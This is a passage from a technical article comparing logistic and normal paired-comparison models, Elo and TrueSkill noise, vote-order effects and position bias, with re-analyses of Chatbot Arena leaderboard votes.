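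D has 1,700 wins and C has 1,690, so Bradley–Terry puts D ahead by about 2 Elo points. A normal-curve fit that starts with C and D level predicts that each beats V about 94 percent of the time and S about 25 percent. At those odds, a surprise against V has 1.33 times the weight it would have at even odds, and a surprise against S has 1.06 times. C's 90 extra wins over V therefore count as 120, and D's 100 extra wins over S count as 106, so the normal fit puts C ahead by about 3 points.

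This reversal requires unusual data. C beats V 990 times, several standard errors more than the roughly 940 wins expected under either curve, and D's result deviates in the opposite direction. When the results roughly follow a smooth curve and the pairings are even, as with the universities, the weights have little effect.

### A reversal from uneven pairings

When pairings are uneven, the two curves can produce different rankings even if both fit the votes perfectly. Suppose four AI models, A, B, M and W, have met in only three pairings of 1,000 votes each. A beat W in 905 votes, B beat M in 750, and M beat W in 750. A and B have never met, so they can be compared only through W, and B is linked to W only through M.

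Three independent gaps are enough to reproduce three win rates exactly, whichever curve converts one into the other. In Elo points, with the curves matched at even odds, the gaps are:

| Gap | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| A over W | 392 | 363 |
| B over M | 191 | 187 |
| M over W | 191 | 187 |
| B over W, by adding the last two | 382 | 374 |
| A over B | +10 | −11 |

Bradley–Terry puts A about 10 points ahead of B and predicts A would win 51.4 percent of votes between them. The normal curve puts B about 11 points ahead and predicts A would win 48.5 percent.

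The ranking reverses because Bradley–Terry and Gaussian ratings imply different win rates for B against W. B is a 3-to-1 favourite over M, and M is a 3-to-1 favourite over W. Under Bradley–Terry these odds multiply, so B is a 9-to-1 favourite over W, which is a win rate of 90.0 percent. Under the normal curve the two gaps add up to 1.349 probits, which is a win rate of 91.1 percent. A's actual win rate against W is 90.5 percent, so A ranks above B under Bradley–Terry and below B under the normal curve. The same reversal would occur if A's win rate were anywhere between 90.0 and 91.1 percent.

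That interval is narrow, and its width depends on how lopsided the steps are. With two steps of 60 percent, it runs from 69.2 to 69.4 percent. With two steps of 90 percent, it runs from 98.8 to 99.5, which looks small but covers about 150 points on the logistic scale. In chains like these, the logistic curve favours a model with one lopsided win over a weak opponent, and the normal curve favours a model that got as far in several moderate steps. (The four-way example with C and D went the other way, because there the results conflicted and the weights decided the matter.)

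The votes don't settle the order of A and B in either fit. The variance of an estimated log-odds is 1/(np(1 − p)), where p is the win rate and n the number of votes. Adding the three pairings gives

1/(1000 × 0.905 × 0.095) + 2/(1000 × 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.0223

The square root is 0.149 logits, or 26 Elo points, more than twice A's lead. Each pairing would need about 28,000 votes for a 10-point lead to equal two standard errors. Even then, the extra votes would only confirm the three win rates, and each curve would still produce its own answer, with a smaller standard error.

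Direct votes between A and B are far more useful. If A and B split 1,000 of these votes evenly, the votes carry more than 80 percent of the weight in either fit. A's lead under Bradley–Terry then shrinks to 1.5 points, and B's lead under the normal curve shrinks to 2 points.

Uneven pairings can distort a ranking much more than this, and changing the curve does not fix the problem. Tang, Wang and Jin construct an example with five players whose true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60 percent of games and do at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. But player 3 is paired only with player 5, the weakest, and wins 99 percent of those games. Player 2 is linked to player 5 only through player 4. Player 2 beats player 4 70 percent of the time, and player 4 beats player 5 just 51 percent of the time. With unlimited games, Bradley–Terry rates player 3 about 640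 Elo points above player 2.

In a simulation of 10,000 games, the confidence intervals for the two ratings were far from overlapping, so the usual error bars do not reveal the problem. Fitting the same win rates with the normal curve still puts player 3 ahead, by roughly 490 points. The results badly violate the assumptions of both models, and the choice of pairings determines which results enter the fit.

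Arena doesn't match models uniformly. In the records that Tang, Wang and Jin used, the ratings of the two models in a battle had a correlation of 0.37, so strong models tended to meet strong ones. Arena reweights rare and common battles, which should bring its Bradley–Terry order closer to the order of average win rates. Reweighting also makes disagreements between the curves less likely, though it can't correct for pairs that never met.

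### Whether data can tell the curves apart

When the curves produce different orders, it is hard in practice to tell which one is right. Hal Stern's *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990) shows that the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models belong to one family. It treats each comparison as a race to r points between two competitors who score at random, each at their own rate. A race to one point gives the Bradley–Terry model. As r grows, the family approaches Thurstone's model, provided one rescales the ratings to stop the favourite from becoming certain to win. There are infinitely many other curves between the two.

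Two years later, Stern published *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992). Later authors, including Hamilton and colleagues, cite it for the finding that these models are very nearly equivalent. Vojnović and Yun (2017), in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, cite Stern when they call it "folklore" that different models of paired comparison predict about equally well. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, instead cite a 2001 study by Handley for the claim that Bradley–Terry and Thurstone give nearly identical estimates and win probabilities. They chose Bradley–Terry for their software partly for this reason.

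The two curves are hard to tell apart because they predict similar win rates. Suppose the normal curve is right, B beats M 75 percent of the time, and M beats W 75 percent of the time. B then beats W 91.1 percent of the time, where Bradley–Terry would predict 90.0. By a rough calculation, detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 5,200 votes on each of the three pairs. If the first two win rates are 60 percent instead, the predictions are 69.4 and 69.2 percent, and the same test takes about a million votes per pair. The Arena records in Tang, Wang and Jin's study contain 1.49 million battles among 129 models, an average of 181 per pair.

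A real test would pool thousands of such triangles, so it would need far fewer votes on each. Nearly all of its information would still come from lopsided pairings, where a few careless votes matter most and a real departure from both curves could easily be mistaken for evidence in favour of one of them.

Vojnović and Yun disagree with the folklore in one respect, finding that the choice of noise distribution can significantly affect how accurately one can estimate the strengths. But their main contrast concerns choices from larger sets. Asking people to pick the best of ten items instead of the better of two barely improves the estimates for many noise distributions, but improves them a great deal for some others. This contrast has little bearing on an ordinary Arena vote, which compares two answers.

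### Learning the curve from the results

One can also estimate F along with the ratings instead of choosing between the two curves. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) does this with isotonic regression, which finds the best fit among all curves that never decrease. Here the curve must also be symmetric, so that the two players' chances of winning add up to 1.

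The procedure starts with an ordinary logistic fit, then sorts the pairs by rating gap. Wherever the observed win rate falls as the gap grows, it averages neighbouring values until the sequence no longer falls. It joins the results with straight lines to form a new curve, then alternates between adjusting the ratings and adjusting the curve. Each round fits the training data at least as well as the last, but too many rounds overfit, so Yamasaki chose the number of rounds by cross-validation.

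In the main simulations, the true curve came from the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails. On that curve, a 99 percent win rate requires a rating gap 32 times as large as a 75 percent win rate does. The multiple is 4.2 for the logistic curve and 3.4 for the normal curve, so the simulations were a much harsher test of using the wrong curve than swapping logistic for normal would be.

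Yamasaki simulated fields of 25 to 400 players with 1, 5 or 25 matches per pair, hid some of the pairs, and repeated each set-up 1,000 times. Rank agreement was measured by Kendall's tau on the hidden pairs, which is higher when more of the predicted winners match the actual ones. With 25 players, 25 matches per pair and 90% of the pairs available for training, the average tau was 0.783 for Bradley–Terry and 0.796 for the isotonic version, which learns the curve. With one match per pair, the averages fell to 0.354 and 0.371. Having 25 matches per pair instead of one raised tau by more than 0.4, while learning the curve raised it by less than 0.02.

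Even that small gain comes mostly from predicting ties, not from reordering players. A learned curve can have a flat stretch at 50 percent, and the model then predicts a tie for any pair whose gap falls within it. Yamasaki attributes the better rank agreement to these ties, which replace predicted wins for pairs that the data can't separate. For predicting win probabilities, the best version in most of the simulations kept the original logistic ratings and replaced only the curve. Because that curve never goes down, this version can turn a predicted win into a tie but not into a loss.

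The results on real sport were similar. Yamasaki used one season each of Premier League football (20 teams), Major League Baseball (30 teams) and men's professional tennis (457 players), and the isotonic model improved rank agreement in most cases. In football and baseball, it predicted win probabilities better only when it had few pairs to learn from. The simulations suggest that ordinary Bradley–Terry overfits in that setting, whatever the true curve is. In tennis the improvement held over a wider range, which might reflect a real departure from the logistic curve. Yamasaki did not include the normal curve in the comparison, and none of the data came from votes on AI models.

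## The order in which votes are processed

The comparisons in the last section used batch fits, which use all the votes at once. Elo's original system and standard TrueSkill instead update the ratings after every vote, so their results depend partly on which votes came last. Processing the same votes in a different order can therefore reorder closely matched models, even when the error curve stays the same.

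Processing the same two votes in a different order can change the final Elo ratings. For example, models A and B both start at 1000 points, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. A is now a 54.6 percent favourite, so it loses 17.5 points when B wins the second vote, and it ends at 998.5 with B at 1001.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are swapped. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the two models equal ratings in both cases.

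Elo updates its ratings after each vote, taking one step to increase the log-likelihood. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *am-ELO* that these steps rarely converge. A batch fit continues until it maximizes the log-likelihood, while Elo stops after the last vote.

*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that an Elo update is an exact gradient step only under the logistic curve. Under the normal curve, a gradient step would also need the extra weight on surprising results described in the last section, which Arpad Elo's formula leaves out. With small steps, his Gaussian version therefore settles around the point where actual wins equal predicted wins. This is the condition for a Bradley–Terry fit, not for a maximum-likelihood fit of Thurstone's model.

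### How much an Elo rating fluctuates

An Elo rating never settles on one value, even if the model's skill is fixed. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, prove that the ratings instead approach a stable distribution. For small K, their average distance from the true skills is at most proportional to √K. Each rating's long-run average also usually differs slightly from the model's true skill.

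The size of the fluctuation is easy to derive for a model that meets equally strong opponents with settled ratings, if one ignores draws. Let x be the error in the model's rating, in Elo points. Near even odds, each point changes the expected result by a = ln(10)/1600, or 0.00144. One update then gives

x(new) = x + K(S − ½ − a·x) = (1 − aK)·x + K(S − ½)

The first term shrinks the old error a little, and the second adds fresh noise with variance K²/4. In the long run the two effects balance, so the variance V satisfies

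V = (1 − aK)²·V + K²/4

Dropping the tiny (aK)² term leaves V ≈ K/(8a) ≈ 87K. The standard deviation is therefore about √(87K) points, or 19 at K = 4 and 53 at K = 32.

Szczecinski uses an equivalent formula and checks it on a simulated league of 30 players. With K averaging 20, the formula predicted a variance of 1,740 and the simulation gave about 1,762. With K = 60, the figures were 5,220 and 5,807, so the formula is a little low when K is large.

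An Elo rating does not keep getting more precise as votes accumulate, because each new vote slightly reduces the influence of all earlier ones. A vote loses half its influence after about 120 more votes involving the same model at K = 4, and after about 15 at K = 32. A batch fit to n votes against the same opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points. So even if a model has received 10,000 votes, its Elo rating at K = 4 is only about as precise as a batch fit to 350 votes. At K = 32, the equivalent is a batch fit to about 43 votes.

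The order of two models depends on the gap between their ratings, both of which fluctuate. The standard deviation of the gap is about √(174K), or 26 points at K = 4 and 75 at K = 32. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45-point lead over o3 in LMArena's sample is its true lead, a single online run would still put o3 ahead about 4 percent of the time at K = 4 and 27 percent of the time at K = 32. If o3's 1.25-point lead over ChatGPT-4o is also its true lead, a run would put ChatGPT-4o ahead nearly half the time at either value of K.

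Szczecinski suggests that two players' ratings should differ by at least √(174K) points before one is confidently called better. At K = 10, a low value by chess standards, this is 42 points. In FIDE's March 2026 list, adjacent players in the top 20 were less than 20 points apart.

The error curve affects the noise from vote order only through its slope at even odds. If the logistic and normal curves have the same slope there, online Elo ratings fluctuate by the same amount with either one.

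### Arena's switch in December 2023

Arena ran into this problem soon after its launch. LMSYS noticed that the online ratings varied considerably and tried to find a K that kept them stable while letting new models climb quickly. It eventually shuffled the votes 1,000 times, ran Elo on each ordering and combined the results. These ratings were consistent, but LMSYS also took its confidence intervals from the spread of the 1,000 runs. That spread measures how much a single run varies, which is much more than the error in an average of 1,000 runs. LMSYS later described the intervals as too wide.

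In December 2023 LMSYS replaced this procedure with a Bradley–Terry fit and bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the votes and refitting the model many times. According to LMSYS, the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same rankings. The switch mainly changed the stated uncertainty, and models with few votes now had visibly wider intervals than the others.

GPT-4-Turbo led the main table in the announcement with 1217 points from 7,007 votes, followed by the June version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-0613) with 1153. The next five models were much closer together:

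| Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-2.1 | 1118 | 5,929 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 1112 | 15,974 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 1108 | 5,929 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 1105 | 2,922 |
| Yi-34B-Chat | 1102 | 3,123 |

These models are all within 16 points of each other. Even at K = 4, the gap between two online ratings has a standard deviation of 26 points, so a single run through the votes could have put the five models in almost any order.

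A batch fit has its own drawback, since it assumes that each name refers to an unchanging model. LMSYS had previously combined the votes for two versions of GPT-4, and it separated them to fit this assumption better. The March version was then rated 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS could not say how much of this gap was real, because the March version had left Arena before many newer models arrived and the voters might also have changed. It brought the March version back, which was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. An online rating for the combined name could have followed such a change without anyone separating the versions, but only with the noise described above.

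### Experiments with shuffled votes

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of order by simulating 1,000 games between models A and B, with A's chance of winning set at 51, 55 or 60 percent. The same results were reshuffled up to 10,000 times, and both ratings started from 1400 on each pass. At 60 percent, the ratings were stable. Near 50 percent, the two ratings repeatedly crossed within a single run, and larger values of K made this worse. The averages levelled off after about 100 shuffles, so the paper recommends at least that many.

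A further test used three models, A, B and C, with games only between A and B and between B and C. The reported standard errors can be used to check the formula for Elo's noise. At K = 16 and with 100 shuffles, they range from 2.7 to 3.3 points, so single runs had a standard deviation of about 27 to 33 points. The formula gives 37 for a large field and 30 for a field of three, where the ratings always add up to the same total.

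Averaging did not always produce the right order. In one scenario, A beat B 75 percent of the time and B beat C 51 percent of the time. At K = 1, the averages over 100 shuffles wrongly put C (1361) above B (1343), with standard errors of about half a point. In every shuffle, the steps were too small to move the ratings far enough from 1400, so averaging did not remove the error. At K = 16, B led C by 7.7 points, close to the 7 points that a 51 percent win rate implies.

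Boubdir and colleagues also used human judgments of answers to 400 prompts, leaving out ties. Flan-t5-xxl beat Flan-t5-xl in 64 percent of comparisons and stayed ahead under different settings. Dolly-v2-7b beat Dolly-v2-12b in only 51 percent. The ranking of the two Dolly models was volatile in single runs but stable with 100 shuffles and a fairly small K.

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) doubt that shuffling the votes is enough. Their paper, *Ranking Unraveled*, is the University of Michigan study that found Glicko the most consistent system. Much of its evidence on Elo comes from SLAM, a set of 2,858 comparisons among 11 models in which each model appeared between 501 and 529 times. They tried 100 values of K and found that the accuracy of Elo's predictions varied more with this setting than Glicko's did with its starting deviation. The best K was below the usual 32. Elo also produced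 different rankings at K = 3 and K = 5, and the positions of orca-mini-3b and neural-chat-7b remained unstable after 1,000 shuffles.

The team ran Elo twice at K = 25, averaging over 10,000 shuffles each time, and the two averages still put two of the models in opposite orders. At K = 25, the gap between two models varies by about 66 points from run to run. Averaging 10,000 runs reduces this variation to about 0.7 points, so two models whose long-run averages differ by less than a point or so can easily swap. This is a reason not to use shuffled Elo to break near-ties, and a batch fit gives a repeatable order with far less computation. The swap does not mean that the order of well-separated models is unstable after 10,000 shuffles.

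A ranking that stays the same when the votes are shuffled can still be wrong. Shuffling doesn't change how many games each model won, so it can't reveal error from having too few votes. If model A's true chance of beating model B is 51 percent, B will win more of their first 1,000 games about a quarter of the time, and any method that uses only those games will then tend to rank B first.

### The am-ELO comparison on Arena votes

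Liu, Li and colleagues compared shuffled Elo with a batch fit on real votes from Arena's first months. They kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 4,321 votes by 42 people on 20 models. They averaged the Elo ratings over 1,000 shuffles. Their batch fit, called m-ELO, is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with ties counted as half-wins.

The two methods predicted votes almost equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.1238 for Elo and 0.1234 for the batch fit, but they ordered some closely ranked models differently. Elo ranked koala-13b above vicuna-7b, and the batch fit ranked vicuna-7b higher. Neither model was clearly ahead in direct votes between them, and both had beaten stronger models equally often, but vicuna-7b had lost less often to both stronger and weaker models. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that Elo put too much weight on koala-13b's many wins over weak models. Their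 explanation is plausible, but about 23 votes per pair are too few to establish which model is better.

The full am-ELO method also gives each voter a sensitivity, θ, which multiplies the rating gap in the logistic formula. A voter whose choices closely follow the overall ranking gets a high θ, and one who tends to vote against it gets a negative θ. The θ values are constrained to add up to 1 because reversing the sign of every rating and every θ would leave all the predictions unchanged. Without this constraint, two of five fits from random starting points ranked the models in the opposite direction from the other three.

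Liu, Li and colleagues flipped or randomised some voters' choices and measured how inconsistent the rankings became. The inconsistency under am-ELO was about 30 percent of its level under Elo or the plain batch fit. Because the batch fit was no more robust than Elo in this test, the improvement came from modelling the voters rather than from removing the effect of order.

### TrueSkill's noise at its default settings

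Standard TrueSkill also updates after every vote, but the size of its steps depends on σ. The drift setting τ determines where σ stops shrinking. Take again a fixed model that plays even opponents with settled ratings, and ignore draws. Under the update formulas given earlier, each vote reduces the variance by about σ⁴/(πβ²), and drift adds τ² before the next vote. The two balance when

σ² ≈ √π·β·τ

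With the default settings, σ² is about 0.615, so σ is 0.78 TrueSkill points, or about 37 Elo points. Further votes will not reduce the uncertainty below that level.

At this level, a vote between evenly matched models moves the mean by σ²·v(0)/c, which equals τ, or 3.9 Elo points. Elo moves a rating by K/2 after an even match, so TrueSkill now behaves almost the same as Elo with K near 8. By the earlier formula, the rating of a model whose skill doesn't change fluctuates by about 26 points. The stated σ of 37 is larger because it includes uncertainty from changes in skill that never happen.

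With its default settings, TrueSkill is therefore about as precise as a batch fit to the model's last 180 votes. If Gemini's true lead over o3 is 45 points, TrueSkill would show o3 ahead about 11 percent of the time. The default drift alone can thus make the two models swap places when TrueSkill replaces Bradley–Terry, even if the Gaussian curve has no effect.

If τ is zero, nothing offsets the loss of variance, and after n votes

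σ² ≈ πβ²/n

σ therefore keeps falling, from about 11 Elo points after 1,000 votes to 3.5 after 10,000. The steps shrink too, so that a vote moves the rating by about a third of a point after 1,000 votes and a thirtieth after 10,000. Early and late votes end up with roughly equal influence, as in an ordinary average, which suits an AI model with fixed weights.

### Using every vote in both directions

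Setting τ to zero makes TrueSkill much less sensitive to order, but some of the effect remains. Landfried and Mocskos give an example with three players and no drift, in which A beats B, then B beats C, and then C beats A. Each player has one win and one loss, so all three should have equal ratings. With β = 1 and a wide starting belief, TrueSkill rates A at −2.7 and the other two close to zero. A won the first game, when B's rating was still very uncertain, and lost the last, when its own rating was high. Starting the same cycle with a different game would put a different player at the bottom.

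If skills are fixed, an exact Bayesian calculation gives the same result in any vote order, because it multiplies the starting belief by one factor for each vote. TrueSkill's result depends on the order because it uses an approximation that keeps only a separate μ and σ for each player after every vote. Suppose A beats B, and B later beats several very strong players. A's win is now stronger evidence of skill, but standard TrueSkill has no record that would let it raise A's rating.

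Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2007) solved this in *TrueSkill Through Time: Revisiting the History of Chess*. Their method stores what each game contributed to the belief about each player. It then returns to each game, removes the old contribution so that the game isn't counted twice, and calculates a new one from the current beliefs about both players. It repeats this for all the games until the ratings stop changing, at which point the order of the games no longer matters. In the three-player cycle, all three ratings come out at zero.

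For players whose skill changes, the method divides the history into periods, such as years, and lets each player's skill drift from one period to the next. It passes information forward and then backward through the years until the estimates converge. The year of a game affects the estimates, but its order within the year does not. Filtering estimates skill from past results only, while smoothing also uses later results. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (2023) compares the two on Tottenham's football results from 2011 to 2023. The smoothed ratings react less to recent matches and follow a more realistic path.

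Computing time is no obstacle for a leaderboard. In 2007, TrueSkill Through Time processed 3.5 million chess games among about 206,000 players in under ten minutes on a desktop computer. With τ set to zero, it is in effect a batch fit of Thurstone's model with a Gaussian prior. It is then a much fairer Gaussian counterpart to Arena's method than standard TrueSkill is, because it uses all the votes together and assumes fixed skills, as Arena's method does.

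### The position of the two answers

The order of answers within a comparison can also matter, since people and AI judges can favour the answer shown first or on the left regardless of quality. TrueSkill Through Time and batch fits do not correct this bias, because it is already in the votes.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, studied the problem in AI judges, language models that compare two answers in place of a human voter. They reanalysed 65,208 judgments from four datasets, with between 10 and 20 judges in each. Their model extends Bradley–Terry:

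log-odds that judge k picks the first answer = λₖ(s₁ − s₂) + bₖ + …

Here s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two models, λₖ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and bₖ is its preference for the first position. The remaining terms cover answer length and whether the judge comes from the same family as either model.

A common remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. This removes the advantage of appearing first, but the judge still looks less sensitive to quality than it is. Let D be the share of times the judge picks the first answer minus the share of times it picks the second, when the two are equally good. For answers close in quality, a fit that omits position estimates the judge's sensitivity at about 1 − D² times its true value. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90 percent of the time, D is 0.8 and the fitted sensitivity is about 36 percent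 of the true value.

Liu, Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on one dataset by estimating position preferences on 594 questions and sensitivities on 198 others. Sensitivity rose for 14 of the 15 judges with usable estimates once the model included position. For Llama-4-Scout, it rose from 0.36 to 0.67. Across the judges, the size of the change followed the 1 − D² formula, with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale.

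Adding a position term also reduced log loss, a measure of prediction error, by 14 to 23 percent on votes not used in the fit. On the MT-Bench dataset, it moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place among six models, and the whole order then matched a ranking from 1,689 human votes. This is encouraging, although the test covered only six models and only the top two had been in the wrong order.

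Replacing the logistic curve with the normal one would not fix any of this, because both curves predict an even split between equally good answers, whichever comes first. Suppose voters pick the first of two equal answers 60 percent of the time, and one model appears first in 55 percent of its comparisons. That model will win 51 percent of votes against its equals, which adds about 7 Elo points to its rating under either curve. The loss of sensitivity also remains. For the judge that picks the first answer 90 percent of the time, a normal fit to results averaged over both orders gives 44 percent of the true sensitivity, compared with 36 percent for a logistic fit.

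The remedy is to add an explicit position term, as Arena did in May 2026 for battles that begin partway through a conversation. Both Bradley–Terry and Gaussian models can include one. A Gaussian leaderboard without that term could easily differ from Arena's on close pairs for this reason alone.

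## Re-analyses of recorded Chatbot Arena votes

Three research teams have run several rating systems on the same recorded Arena votes. They compared complete systems, so a difference between two systems' results may not come from the error curve. In several cases, the formulas from earlier sections are enough to work out which part is responsible.

### Predicting 1.49 million battles

Tang, Wang and Jin used 1,493,621 battles among 129 AI models, along with records from seven games. Each rating system went through the battles in order and predicted every result before using it to update the ratings. The measure of accuracy was log loss. If p is the predicted chance that the left-hand model wins, and o is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw, one battle costs

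loss = −[ o ln p + (1 − o) ln(1 − p) ]

Lower is better, and a system that always predicts 50 percent scores 0.6931.

| Records | Games per player | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.0009 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | 0.0005 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.0036 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | 0.6308 | 0.0083 |
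| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | 0.6321 | 0.0122 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | 0.6209 | 0.0033 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | 0.5995 | 0.0105 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5828 | 0.0139 |

The three systems perform almost equally well on Arena. Elo's loss equals that of a forecaster who gives every actual winner a 51.65 percent chance, compared with 51.67 percent for Glicko and 51.63 percent for TrueSkill. A method that ignored ratings and used each pair's past win rate did slightly worse, with a loss of 0.6619, although it used 8,256 win rates instead of 129 ratings.

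The systems differ much more in games where each player has only 39 to 201 results. This fits the earlier calculation that TrueSkill's prior has almost no influence after 1,000 votes, a total that the average model in these Arena records far exceeded. TrueSkill did best in chess, Go, tennis and Renju, but Glicko, which uses a logistic curve, also beat Elo in chess, Go and tennis.

TrueSkill's small deficit on Arena isn't good evidence against the normal curve either. If the logistic curve were exactly right, using the normal curve would worsen the score by about 0.0002 per vote in pairings that the favourite wins 72.5 percent of the time, and by less in closer ones. Only very lopsided pairings would worsen it much more. TrueSkill trails Elo by 0.0004, but the two systems also differed in other ways. Elo's step size shrank as votes accumulated, unlike the constant K of ordinary Elo. The TrueSkill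 update that Tang, Wang and Jin print multiplies each change in rating by 2o − 1, which is zero for a draw, so a draw leaves the ratings unchanged. In Elo and Glicko, a draw pulls the two ratings together.

### A test that rejects Bradley–Terry

Tang, Wang and Jin also tested whether the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes. They split the battles at random into two halves, used one half to construct two extra variables for every battle, and added these variables to a Bradley–Terry regression on the other half. If the model is right, the extra variables can improve the fit only by chance. The test statistic is

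Λ = 2 (log L with the extra variables − log L without them)

which follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom when Bradley–Terry holds.

For most of the games, the extra variables were the two players' ratings from the first half. On Arena, the test with these variables did not reject the rating model, but it could not have detected a wrong error curve. This is because the difference between the two ratings adds nothing to a regression that already has a coefficient for every AI model, and the researchers had swapped the two sides of each battle at random, which cancels any effect of the sum.

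They therefore gave each model i two numbers, uᵢ and vᵢ, and built the extra variables from the products uᵢvⱼ and uⱼvᵢ, whose difference can represent circular preferences. This version rejected Bradley–Terry on Arena with p = 0.001. Another version used each model's online Elo rating just before the battle and gave p below 10⁻¹⁰. That version allows for matchmaking that depends on earlier results, but it also responds to change over time. If hosted models or voters changed during the roughly 16 months of records, a recent rating would carry information that a single fixed rating lacks.

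Rejecting the logistic model does not favour the normal one, because the test responds to several kinds of misfit. One of them is indeed a normal error curve. If x is the gap in skill, θᵢ − θⱼ, the normal curve gives log-odds of roughly ax + bx³, where the logistic curve gives only ax. The cube expands to

(θᵢ − θⱼ)³ = θᵢ³ − θⱼ³ − 3(θᵢ²θⱼ − θⱼ²θᵢ)

The ratings can absorb θᵢ³ and θⱼ³ because each depends on only one model. The remaining term has the form uᵢvⱼ − uⱼvᵢ, with u = θ² and v = θ. The same extra variables can therefore fit circular preferences, a normal curve or some mixture of other departures, and a low p-value doesn't show which is present.

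The size of the misfit is more informative. Tang, Wang and Jin compared the best Bradley–Terry fit in hindsight with the best fit of a richer model that gives each AI model four u's and four v's. On Arena the two fits were so close that the richer model had no advantage, even with this many votes. The expansion above shows that the richer model can closely approximate a normal curve. So unless the search for the richer model's best fit missed a much better one, switching to a normal curve could improve predictions on these votes only very slightly.

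Bradley–Terry ratings can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of models. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested this condition on Arena votes and found departures larger than sampling noise would produce. Xing concluded that no single score per model can represent the votes, but the test only covers log-odds, and a curve other than the logistic might still fit. In the earlier chain of B, M and W, with win rates of 75, 75 and 91.1 percent, the log-odds around the loop sum to 1.10 + 1.10 − 2.33 = −0.13, so Bradley–Terry ratings cannot fit exactly. The corresponding probits sum to zero, so a normal curve fits the same win rates with one skill per model.

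*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined the misfit more closely, using 1.8 million Arena votes. For each pair of models, it compared the log-odds in their direct votes with the log-odds implied by their results against shared opponents. Bradley–Terry predicts a slope of 1 when the first is plotted against the second. For models from different companies, the slope was 0.99. The main departures were between related models. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models imply 60.3 percent.

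The slope was also slightly above 1, at 1.08, among the fifth of unrelated pairs with the closest ratings. The normal curve predicts a slope slightly below 1 for these pairs, because most of their shared opponents are clearly stronger or weaker than both models, and at such distances the normal curve turns the same difference in skill into a larger difference in log-odds. The result may have other causes, but switching to the normal curve would increase the discrepancy.

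The misfit hardly affects the ranking. Bakshi and colleagues refitted the ratings with a correction for related models, and the new order had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the old one. Ratings changed by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, and no model moved by more than three places. On a newer and much smaller set of votes, a correction based on how similarly two models write changed ratings by up to 21 points.

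### Ties as evidence of equal skill

Raphael Tang's group, whose study of draws supplied the tie rate quoted earlier, compared four rating systems on three sets of Arena battles: 106,000 text conversations with 55 models, 24,000 search tasks with 13, and 30,000 conversations about images with 17. Each system predicted a win, a loss or a draw before each update. The group then repeated the runs, leaving draws out of the updates but still including them in the predictions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for two of the sets.

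| System | Search, all updates | Search, no draw updates | Images, all updates | Images, no draw updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94 | 45.03 | 42.80 | 45.07 |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95 | 47.91 | 46.88 | 47.03 |
| Online Bradley–Terry | 46.28 | 47.29 | 46.96 | 47.46 |
| TrueSkill | 46.86 | 46.90 | 47.17 | 47.45 |

On the text conversations, with draws excluded from the scoring, TrueSkill predicted 61.5 percent of votes correctly, Glicko-2 61.3 percent and Bradley–Terry 60.9 percent. These three systems are nearly level throughout, and Elo trails them by a median of 3.6 percentage points.

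The Bradley–Terry system here is an online version, not the batch fit that Arena uses. It adds η(S − E) to a rating after each vote, which is Elo's formula with a different step size. It also treats a draw as a win plus a loss, both calculated from the same starting ratings, so a draw moves the ratings twice as far as Elo's half-win would with the same step. In the table, online Bradley–Terry is at most 0.6 points from TrueSkill, which has a different curve, but 2.3 and 4.2 points from Elo, which has the same curve. Step size therefore probably mattered far more in these runs than the choice between a logistic and a normal curve.

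Ignoring draws raised accuracy by 3.0 percent for Elo, 1.1 percent for Bradley–Terry, 0.7 percent for Glicko-2 and 0.5 percent for TrueSkill. These are relative gains, so 1.1 percent means about half a percentage point. Leaving out the same number of battles at random did not help, so the gains did not come from making fewer updates. Tang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that Elo may have gained most because it does not track uncertainty. But online Bradley–Terry does not track it either, and it gained only about a third as much. Large rating updates are a simpler explanation, since they let each uninformative vote disturb the ratings more.

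To find out when draws happen, the team had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 37 percent more likely than average for the easiest prompts and 35 percent more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect. Draws were clearly less common only in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps, where they were 4 to 11 percent less likely.

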